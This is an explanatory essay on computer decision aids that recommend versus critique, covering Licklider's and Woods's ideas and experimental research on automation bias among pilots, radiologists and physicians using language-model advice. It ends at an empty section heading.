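# Decision aids that critique rather than decide: automation bias and human-machine symbiosis

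## Two ways a machine can help a person decide

A decision aid is any computer system that gives advice, analysis or warnings to someone making a decision. Pilots use such systems to stay clear of terrain, doctors to choose treatments, and intelligence analysts to sort incoming reports. The operator is the person who makes the decision with the machine's help.

Engineers have built two broad kinds of decision aid. A recommending aid gives an answer first, which the operator then accepts or rejects. A critiquing aid, or critic, takes the operator's proposal and points out errors, risks or alternatives. Both can draw on the same stored knowledge, and both leave the final choice with a person. They differ in whether the aid's answer or the person's comes first, and that order affects how much of the person's own judgment goes into the decision.

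### A drug choice, worked both ways

A doctor is treating a 74-year-old man for a chest infection. The patient also takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting and interacts with many antibiotics. During the visit, he mentions that he has been taking his wife's leftover amoxicillin for four days and feels no better.

A recommending aid starts from facts about the patient, such as age, symptoms, test results, allergies and current prescriptions, which the doctor types in or the program reads from the medical record. The program then works out an answer and displays it, perhaps as a ranked list with amoxicillin first at 0.7 and doxycycline second at 0.2. On request it may explain its answer, usually by giving the reasons that favour it. The doctor's only remaining task is to accept the first drug or override it.

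In this case she ought to override it. The program has no field for borrowed pills, so its ranking is based on the false assumption that the patient has taken nothing. This is an example of brittleness, a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study of how airmen and automated systems can work together, traces brittle automation to earlier approaches in which designers gave limited thought to the human operator.

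With a critiquing aid, the doctor makes up her mind first. She knows that amoxicillin has failed, so she proposes clarithromycin, another common antibiotic. The program uses her proposal and the patient's record to produce three comments. Clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding. Doxycycline is an alternative, though it also calls for some care with warfarin. If the doctor keeps clarithromycin, the patient needs an extra blood test within days. The doctor had forgotten about the warfarin, and she can now change the drug or keep it and order the test. The program is just as brittle as before, since it still has no record of the borrowed pills, but the doctor already took them into account when she chose clarithromycin.

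Either aid can fail because of how the person uses it. Over-reliance means accepting machine advice when it is wrong, as the doctor would do by prescribing more amoxicillin. Under-reliance means rejecting advice when it is right, as she would do by dismissing the warfarin warning because the last ten warnings were trivial. The patient depends on joint performance, which is the accuracy or quality of the decisions that operator and aid reach together. It can't be judged from how often the program alone picks the right drug, because a very accurate program does no good if the doctor ignores it, and a mediocre one may happen to catch the slips that a tired doctor makes.

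Critics also developed partly in medicine. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, traced them in part to the tradition of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics. Researchers in that tradition saw that the program's advice could conflict with the preferences of a reasonably competent doctor, and that someone had to resolve the conflict. Perry Miller's book *Expert Critiquing Systems* brought the approach to a wider audience in 1986. HELP, a hospital system that Hagglund counts as a variant, monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert whenever it detected a reason against the treatment, although its builders did not think of this as critiquing. Hagglund also pointed out that a critic can be useful in fields where no program is good enough to produce a complete solution, because it only needs to contribute something useful about part of the proposal.

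### Licklider's partnership

The idea that a computer might test a person's reasoning predates these programs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed a term for it from biology. One insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larva lives and feeds inside the fruit, so neither species can survive without the other. Licklider hoped people and computers would depend on each other in a similar way. Human-machine symbiosis is a division of work in which person and machine each supply what the other lacks, so that together they decide better than either would alone.

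Licklider distinguished human-machine symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the older one, machines extended a person's arm or eye, and the person supplied all the direction. In the newer one, engineers tried to automate a whole system and left the functions they could not automate to people. The people in such a system, he wrote, were "there more to help than to be helped".

Licklider criticized the computers of his day for something close to what engineers now call brittleness. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and when an unforeseen one arose, the whole process stopped until someone extended the program. Many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and he believed that people would solve them faster by guided trial and error, with the computer "turning up flaws in the reasoning" as they went.

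He based his view of how people and machines should divide work partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, the relations were obvious. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, the record led him to think that machines could do most of the work in a technical job without making its central judgments.

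In the partnership he foresaw, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and evaluate what the machine produces. They also handle very improbable situations when these arise. He already considered this one of the operator's most important functions, since many small probabilities can add up to a large one. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data. It simulates, plots, retrieves information and answers questions. When there is enough basis for a formal statistical analysis, it also makes elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action.

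That last function is a critic's. But unlike later writers, Licklider was also content for a computer to suggest a course of action, as the American air-defence system SAGE already did, provided that the machine kept to a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. He also thought the partnership might be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He cited a study group's estimate that machines would do militarily significant thinking alone by 1980. By his reckoning this left about fifteen years in which to use the partnership, though he said the number "may be 10 or 500".

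### Woods's objection to the machine expert

By the mid-1980s programmers had working expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods of the Westinghouse research centre argued that designers were putting too much effort into the machine and too little into how people would use it. He described a hypothetical computer consultant in which the user starts a session and the machine controls data gathering and offers a solution. The user may ask for a justification, then acts on the solution or overrides it. Woods left readers to judge how typical this was, but added that developers had built real systems this way and that commercial pressure favoured more of them.

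In such a system, the person fetches data for the machine and filters out its poor solutions. Woods remarked that designers had stopped asking how to connect the machine to its user and had begun asking how to use the human to connect the machine to the world. If users then disliked the product, its makers tended to blame the users, but Woods thought the dislike was more often a symptom of bad design.

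Woods worried most about the filtering job, in which the person is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its solution. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. Some users will always find grounds to reject the machine's solution, while others will never override it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. These are the extreme forms of under-reliance and over-reliance. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist doesn't face quite the same problem, because she generally hands over both the authority and the responsibility.

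Filtering is also difficult. Woods used signal detection theory to divide it into how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and how much evidence the person requires before accepting or rejecting one. In 1985 researchers knew very little about what affects either. Some expertise is surely necessary, and a person who no longer works through problems may lose it. The machine's numbers can also mislead. In the drug case, scores of 0.7 and 0.2 look like measurements, but the method behind them may justify only ranking the two drugs. A likelihood also leaves out consequences. It may be right to treat an improbable illness that kills within a day before a probable one that doesn't.

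One of his examples, from a 1984 account of chip design, shows that a nearly complete solution can be of little use. A program lays out the wiring of an integrated circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program placed things as it did or why it couldn't connect those five, so he has to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

An obvious remedy is for the operator to work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. Woods thought this plausible but doubted that it went far enough, because two problem-solvers would be doing the same work and a more diverse arrangement might be more reliable.

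His alternative was to treat person and machine as one "joint cognitive system", an idea he had developed with Erik Hollnagel. They defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change its actions. People and some programs fit this definition. Woods proposed that a person and a machine together also fit it, and that designers should build and test them as a unit. He wanted their joint performance to exceed what either could achieve alone.

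A designer who knows that doctors misdiagnose still has to find out which part of the work goes wrong before deciding what to build. If people fix on their first idea and stop considering others, a useful aid should widen their search. Woods asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would widen the search or narrow it further. He also drew on observations of advisers who helped computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that was similar to the user's but not the same. In the better sessions, the two people shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good adviser can answer questions about a plan, such as what would happen if the user carried it out, what side effects it would have and what has to be in place first.

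He saw two ways to build that into a machine. One was a critic that comments on the operator's plan. The other was a graphic display that lets the operator see the structure of the problem directly, without an explicit adviser.

This is an argument about design, and Woods had little evidence that joint systems of this kind would do better in practice. He also accepted that an automated decision system is reasonable when the problem is a dangerous environment, and that a redundant second solver may be right when the problem is human inconsistency or lapses of memory. His proposal, like Licklider's, depends on both the person and the machine having something to contribute. Woods wrote that the assumption of an incompetent user was "almost always unwarranted". That was fair for the expert systems of 1985, but it has to be checked again for each new machine and task.

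### Degrees of automation

Both kinds of aid belong to a wider range of automation. The simplest systems only display data. Others interpret the data, recommend a response, or act while a person supervises, and the most automated act on their own without human involvement. In 2010 Christopher Wickens and four colleagues described degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes on a later stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates the idea with alarms. A master alarm that signals only that something is wrong has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the alarm identifies the critical situation, and higher still if the system also advises on the response. A recommending aid therefore sits at the stage of choosing a response, just short of acting. A critic is harder to place. It usually belongs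 somewhat lower because it evaluates a choice without making one, but a critic that names a preferred alternative comes close to recommending, and one that blocks a prescription until the doctor changes it has arguably gone further than recommending. The scale measures how much the machine does but not whether the person or the machine goes first, so two aids with similar degrees of automation can leave the operator with very different work.

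Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, thinks moving up this scale can be unsafe even when a person keeps the last word. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) drew on her 2012 book with Jones to argue that people do not form their decisions independently of a machine's recommendation. The machine's errors can then compound the person's own, making the two together less reliable.

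An invented example shows why independence matters. Suppose that the program in the drug case is wrong one time in ten, and that the doctor, working alone, would be wrong equally often. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about one case in a hundred. In nearly all the other cases where one of them erred, they would disagree, and the disagreement would prompt a second look. If the doctor instead accepts whatever the program displays, her check adds nothing, and the pair is wrong one time in ten. Real operators presumably fall between these extremes, and automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary information too little, moves them towards accepting whatever the program displays.

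Designers of decision aids offer recommendations because unaided people make mistakes, but a recommendation alters the human judgment that was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. According to the U.S. Air Force study, one known problem of automation is that people take longer to decide when they have a decision aid, often without the gain in accuracy its designers wanted. A critic partly avoids influencing the doctor's judgment, because she has already committed to clarithromycin before she sees any machine output. But she still has to decide what to do about the critique, and a mistaken one could lead her to abandon a sound choice.

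## How machine advice biases the person who receives it

Automation bias draws people into mistakes that they would probably have avoided alone. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong answer is not showing this bias if she would have chosen the same drug anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in computer-assisted pathology, describes a measure of the bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. It counts "negative consultations", in which someone first reaches the right answer, then sees the machine's wrong one and switches. This test is strict, but it misses every case in which the person saw the machine's answer before forming a view.

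### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of software that highlights targets on a radar screen. If the software fails to highlight a target, even an experienced operator may miss it, although he would have spotted it without help.

A commission error means acting on wrong machine advice despite available evidence against it. The doctor in the drug case would commit one if she prescribed more amoxicillin because the program ranked it first, even though the patient had told her it wasn't working. She would commit an omission error if the program's list of interactions left out warfarin and she therefore assumed that clarithromycin was safe.

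An operator can avoid a commission error by comparing the aid's advice with the other available information, because the two conflict. An omission error comes with no such warning, so to avoid it the operator has to keep watching everything as though the aid were not there, which removes much of the reason for having one.

### What happens between the advice and the decision

Advice first changes where people look. Without an aid, a doctor builds up a picture from the patient, the chart and the test results. With a ranked list on the screen, she consults those sources only if she has some reason to doubt the list. Looking may not be enough, because she can discount what she finds or fail to take in a reading that contradicts the list. A rule that forces people to open the chart keeps them from skipping the check but doesn't prevent these other two errors.

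The advice also acts as an anchor. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given figure or answer and adjust too little. A doctor who sees amoxicillin at 0.7 is likely to ask whether she has reason to depart from it, which is an easier question than what she would prescribe without the advice.

She then tends to look for signs that amoxicillin fits, and most chest infections have some. She can also remember signs that were not there. Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer screens in place of most dials, to describe decisions they had just made in flight scenarios. The pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A person who does this can sincerely report that she checked the evidence and that it agreed with the machine.

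Finally, people put in less effort because the machine seems to have done the work. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered protocol for a trial with doctors, lists several possible reasons, including diffusion of responsibility (feeling less answerable for a task because another party shares it), cognitive offloading (leaving a device to do one's thinking) and overconfidence in technology. Language models might make this worse, since fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the answer warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

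Most experiments record only the final decision, so they cannot say which of these processes produced a given mistake.

### The first experiments

The best-known early test compared how people with and without an aid handled the same events. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed this line of research with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and described the test in *Automation*, the final report of a NASA-funded project. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information,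 but that the gauges and map were always right.

In six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert although a response was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (about 41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3 per cent). In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

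Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for the students working alone. An airline that looked only at the average would have had good reason to install the aid. The aid improved responses on the many events it handled correctly and worsened them on the few it got wrong, where the students working alone made almost no errors.

The students followed the aid against instruments they knew to be perfect, even though they underestimated its accuracy, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain these results well. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students guessed about 81 and 82 per cent. Both groups reported similar effort and difficulty. Errors correlated most strongly with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, at 0.66 for commission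 errors and 0.44 for omission errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures come from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in afterwards, so they can't show that the feeling caused the errors.

Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this because no participant had a fallible human lookout instead of the machine. Gaube and colleagues later came closer to testing the claim by labelling some advice as coming from an AI, although people had written all of it. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. At least some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general susceptibility to advice. It is still as much of a problem for designers of decision aids,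 who have to decide when the advice should appear.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so research with professional pilots matters. Mosier, Skitka and Heers designed flight scenarios in which pilots could make both omission and commission errors. They held some pilots accountable for their performance to make them more careful, but this had no significant effect. When they went back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Perhaps a sense of responsibility protects people but an experimenter can't easily create one. Careful pilots may also just be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

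Another possible safeguard is a second person. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs of pilot and co-pilot. Some heard the usual instruction that they *could* check the aid against the gauges. Others heard that they *must* check it, and a further group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

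Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" affected either kind of error. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors: that group followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.31 among those who had to check and 3.84 among those who could check but didn't have to. No form of training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment. This may be because someone who knows about commission errors can look at the gauge each time an instruction appears, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event. A parallel NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, although it had no single pilots for comparison.

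### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model

Complacency, a problem related to automation bias, is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically by someone who has other tasks to do. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed them together, sorting the experiments by the mental processes involved. They concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both.

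Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick task requires constant manual control and visual attention, while the aid seems to be monitoring the gauges, so students focus on the joystick. If the aid then misses a gauge in the red, the student misses it too, which is an omission error. If the aid reports that a normal gauge is in the red, the student may press the button without looking, or look at the gauge without registering the reading, which leads to a commission error. Before Parasuraman and Manzey's review, researchers tended to treat automation bias as a special case of decision bias, a fault in how people weigh evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it also depends on whether people pay attention to the evidence at all.

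How far attention shifts depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and these influence one another over time. When an operator stops checking a reliable aid, usually nothing goes wrong, so the next check seems less necessary. Noticing a failure can reverse this, and failures appear to affect people more strongly than a run of successes. But once she has stopped checking, she is likely to miss the failures.

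Their conclusions about remedies were discouraging. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which can also affect teams, but training can reduce it. Skitka's lesson about the two errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, though people still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

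In a more recent experiment, experience reduced the harm that wrong advice did to radiologists' accuracy but did not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which gave the supposed product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The two groups performed almost equally well with correct advice, so a hospital that audited only those cases could not tell which of its staff could catch a mistake. The exact figures should not be applied to a real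 clinic, because the product was simulated and had a high error rate.

### What raises and lowers the bias

Most human-factors research has linked automation bias to multitasking, as the attentional model would predict. But a 2017 review by Lyell and colleagues also found it in people who had only one task, and suggested that it might arise because the machine is hard to check. A student can compare an instruction with a gauge in a second, but a doctor may have to reason through a whole case again to verify a diagnosis, and at some point it becomes easier to accept the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that people defer more to a program as its output becomes harder to check.

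According to the same paper, visual or written explanations of a program's answer do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. Explanations are meant to make the answer easier to check, but reasons in favour of a wrong answer may instead give the reader more reason to believe it.

The evidence that time pressure also contributes to this bias is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that its influence depends on the task. Experience and confidence have clearer effects. Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a program disagreed with it, and other research has found that less confident people seek more advice. Revising a diagnosis more often isn't necessarily a fault, because junior doctors may have more mistakes to correct.

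Attitudes toward AI matter even when a task has clear right answers. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less changed its labels more often. They sometimes changed labels that were already right, but they missed fewer mistakes and were more accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people quickly learn from an aid's failures, though ten tables may have been too few for much learning.

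There is also a serious objection to much of the experimental evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no expertise in the question and every reason to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker in three studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work. Another four studies found no automation bias, and all four used experts on suitable tasks.

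That criticism is fair for the studies with online workers and probably for those with students. It is less convincing for the pilots and radiologists, who were doing recognizable versions of their own jobs. Still, nobody in those experiments could crash an aircraft or miss a real cancer, so the size of the bias in ordinary professional work is less certain than its existence.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

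*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested whether doctors who understood language models would still accept their mistakes. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers.

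Doctors offered flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors offered flawed recommendations also had a correct leading diagnosis in a smaller share of cases, by 18.3 percentage points. Looking at the recommendations was optional. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

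If these scores cover all six cases, the effect on the cases with flawed advice was presumably larger than 14 points, because half of the treatment group's advice was sound. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. Some of the gap may therefore reflect help that the treatment group didn't get rather than right answers it gave up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice can be worse than no advice.

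A second randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design to test a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark test. For each case, they were also shown a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgment of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

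The result suggests that a warning tied to a particular case can help where Skitka's constant "Verify" did not. When the same word appears with every instruction, the operator can't use it to decide which one to doubt. But the doctors got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The doctors may also have begun to trust the traffic light much as they had trusted ChatGPT, in which case their accuracy would depend on the three models that produce the traffic light.

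Another weakness of planted errors is that a researcher chose them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used the errors a program made on its own. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw the program's answer with the medical sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

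When doctors had started out right and the program was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6 per cent. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The groups are small and nobody assigned the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been the harder ones. Even so, these doctors had read the evidence before changing their minds, and checking it made some of them more confident in a wrong answer.

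### Why people also reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is right, which leads to under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with members of the American public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Switching to follow incorrect advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting correct advice counted as algorithm aversion. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 per cent among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets. Algorithm aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but did not seem any readier to accept good advice.

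Chanda and colleagues found that the same doctors both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. In 171 decisions, the doctor started out wrong and the program was right. The doctors adopted the correct answer in 110 of these and rejected it in the other 61. They gave up a right answer when the program was wrong 17 times. The rates of the two mistakes were practically equal, because the doctors rejected about 36 per cent of the good advice that could have helped them and accepted about 35 per cent of the bad advice that could have hurt them. The counts differed because the program was right more often than it was wrong, which gave the doctors more opportunities to reject good advice.

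A person who can't reliably tell good advice from bad will rely on it too much on some occasions and too little on others. Making her more sceptical reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, as it did among the people who disliked AI and changed labels that were already right. Chanda and colleagues argue that their doctors did not show automation bias in its pure form, which would mean adopting nearly all of the program's answers, right or wrong. The doctors did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough, so a general warning to trust the program less would have prevented some errors and caused others.

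Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement between studies. The cadets and dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, and people tend to defend a position they have already taken. Skitka's students received the aid's advice as events unfolded, and the radiologists had a suggested score for each mammogram they rated. The advice could influence them before they had formed a judgment, and the machine's errors swayed them much more. The tasks and participants also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

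## Why a human check misses poor recommendations

Because decision aids are brittle, designers usually leave the final choice to a person, who is supposed to notice and reject poor recommendations. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, call this the typical "safety valve". The pilots, students and radiologists in the experiments described so far often failed to catch poor recommendations. The flight-planning study behind the 1997 paper helps to show why, because its pilots thought aloud as they worked. The researchers could therefore follow their thinking from when they first saw a poor recommendation to when they accepted or rejected it.

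### Three versions of a flight planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a program for rerouting aircraft in flight. Crews often have to reroute because storms move, runways close or passengers fall ill. One monitor showed a map with the aircraft, the weather and up to four possible routes. A second listed the altitude, winds and turbulence on each leg, along with total time, fuel and distance. Pilots could zoom in on the map and switch between the current weather and a one-hour forecast.

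The three versions of the program differed in how much of the planning the computer did. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes. The constraints version added a search tool that found the shortest route to the pilot's chosen destination within the limits he set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version included both tools and also displayed a new route as soon as it detected a problem with the original. Its default settings allowed no turbulence or rain.

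The automatic version is therefore a recommending aid. The sketching version is closer to a critic because the computer evaluates what the pilot proposes, although it returns only figures and no criticism.

The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Neither their flying experience nor their computer experience appeared to be related to how well they did. After about an hour and a half of training, they all worked the same four problems in the same order.

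### The storm forecast

The researchers chose the third problem because it exposed a flaw in the program. In it, a flight has just left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms are scattered across its path. The storm tops range from 28,000 to 43,000 feet, but the aircraft can't climb above 33,000, so the pilot has to find a way around the worst of them.

The program planned as though the weather forecast were certain, so asking for a perfectly smooth flight led to the more dangerous route. With its default settings, it produced an eastern route between two large, severe storms. The forecast map showed a gap there, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two might have grown and merged. If a pilot relaxed the settings to allow light turbulence and light rain, the program produced a western route, which the researchers considered more reasonable.

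One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, as did three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group.

The automatic group had seen the computer recommend sound routes in the first two problems, which may have made the pilots readier to accept its recommendation in the third. Because everyone worked through the problems in the same order, the experiment can't show how much this mattered.

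### Why "blind trust" is the wrong description

The four pilots in the automatic group seem to have examined the problem themselves rather than simply doing what the computer told them. All 30 pilots looked at the weather radar for this third problem, and nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one class of route in detail, typically one east of the storms and one west. Only five pilots in the sketching group and three in the constraints group did the same. Nobody in the automatic group had explored a second class of route in the first problem, and only four had in the second, so these pilots seem to have recognized that the third problem needed more care.

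One participant first compared the eastern route with the original flight plan, before he had looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

Several others in the automatic group also found the better route, ruled it out because of turbulence, saw no other plausible alternative and fell back on the route that had been on the screen from the start. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of shortcut elimination by aspects. A person drops an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits against those of the remaining options. This saves effort and often does little harm. Here it favoured the computer's route, because the pilots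 tested the western route for turbulence but don't appear to have asked what would happen on the eastern route if the storms moved.

Forecast turbulence was also a poor criterion for comparing routes, because the program had searched specifically for a route without any. A pilot who used it was checking the program's answer against the same forecast that had caused the program's error. To catch the error, the pilot needed knowledge the program lacked, such as how far a storm can depart from its forecast. Airline pilots have that knowledge, but Layton and colleagues found that those who saw the computer's suggestion reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all.

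A pilot in the constraints group received the same suggested eastern route and rejected it. He too sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence near the end, but he changed the altitude of that leg to a higher one to avoid it. He then looked into the cause of the turbulence, compared the two routes again and tried a variation on the western one. He finally chose his first western route, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed. The pilot in the automatic group had given up on the western route because of the turbulence instead of trying to fix the problem.

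Pilots can also make this error without a recommendation. The pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route found it without any suggestion from the computer. He chose one navigation point at a time by looking at the storms nearby, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also looked at the forecast map while planning a part of the flight for which he needed the current weather. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, where there were none at the time, and this probably contributed to his decision to turn east. He said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable.

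These debriefings cast doubt on relying on a human check. Both pilots could recognize the better route, so lack of expertise was not the problem. A rule requiring operators to consider an alternative would not have helped the pilot in the automatic group, because he had already considered one.

### How the program shaped what pilots noticed

Layton and colleagues thought labels such as "overreliance" were too shallow to guide a designer. They preferred to explain a pilot's choice by what each version of the program led him to look at.

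The clearest example comes from the first problem, a flight from Portland to Northbrook with a line of thunderstorms across the route. All 30 pilots decided to pass north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and nine in the automatic group chose the computer's path, which turned south again close to the edge of the weather. Only two in the sketching group did, while six stayed farther north.

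A pilot who was sketching his route had to decide at a navigation point whether to begin turning south. He zoomed in to pick the next point and saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, which prompted him to consider what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Pilots who received a complete route from the computer mostly viewed it on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the weather. Half of them never displayed the network of air routes from which they could have chosen a different path.

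Nobody made a serious mistake in this problem, since both northern paths were reasonable. But these pilots had worked in a way that let them skip a close look at the storm, which prepared them poorly for the third problem, where the danger lay in the uncertainty of the forecast. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make people neglect this uncertainty, but they did not foresee that this would affect choices in the first problem. They remarked that, as designers, they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

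Having to do more of the planning also led some pilots to choose worse routes. In the second problem, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south into headwinds, while all ten in the automatic group and nine in the constraints group took the better route to the north. The southern routes used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in the sketching group had never opened the wind display. In the third problem, another pilot in the sketching group avoided the gap between the storms by going around them to the east, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

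Some designers argue that people who do more of the work will stay alert and catch unusual situations. Layton and colleagues thought this was too simple, because one pilot had produced the poor eastern route by himself and others had wasted fuel. They wanted the computer to help with the search while giving the pilot a reason to examine the data, perhaps by showing the best route on each side of a storm.

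The pilots were enthusiastic about the program. One said of colleagues in airline operations, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." A pilot may like a tool that has just led him towards a storm, so users evidently can't be relied on to report this kind of influence.

### What a study of this size can establish

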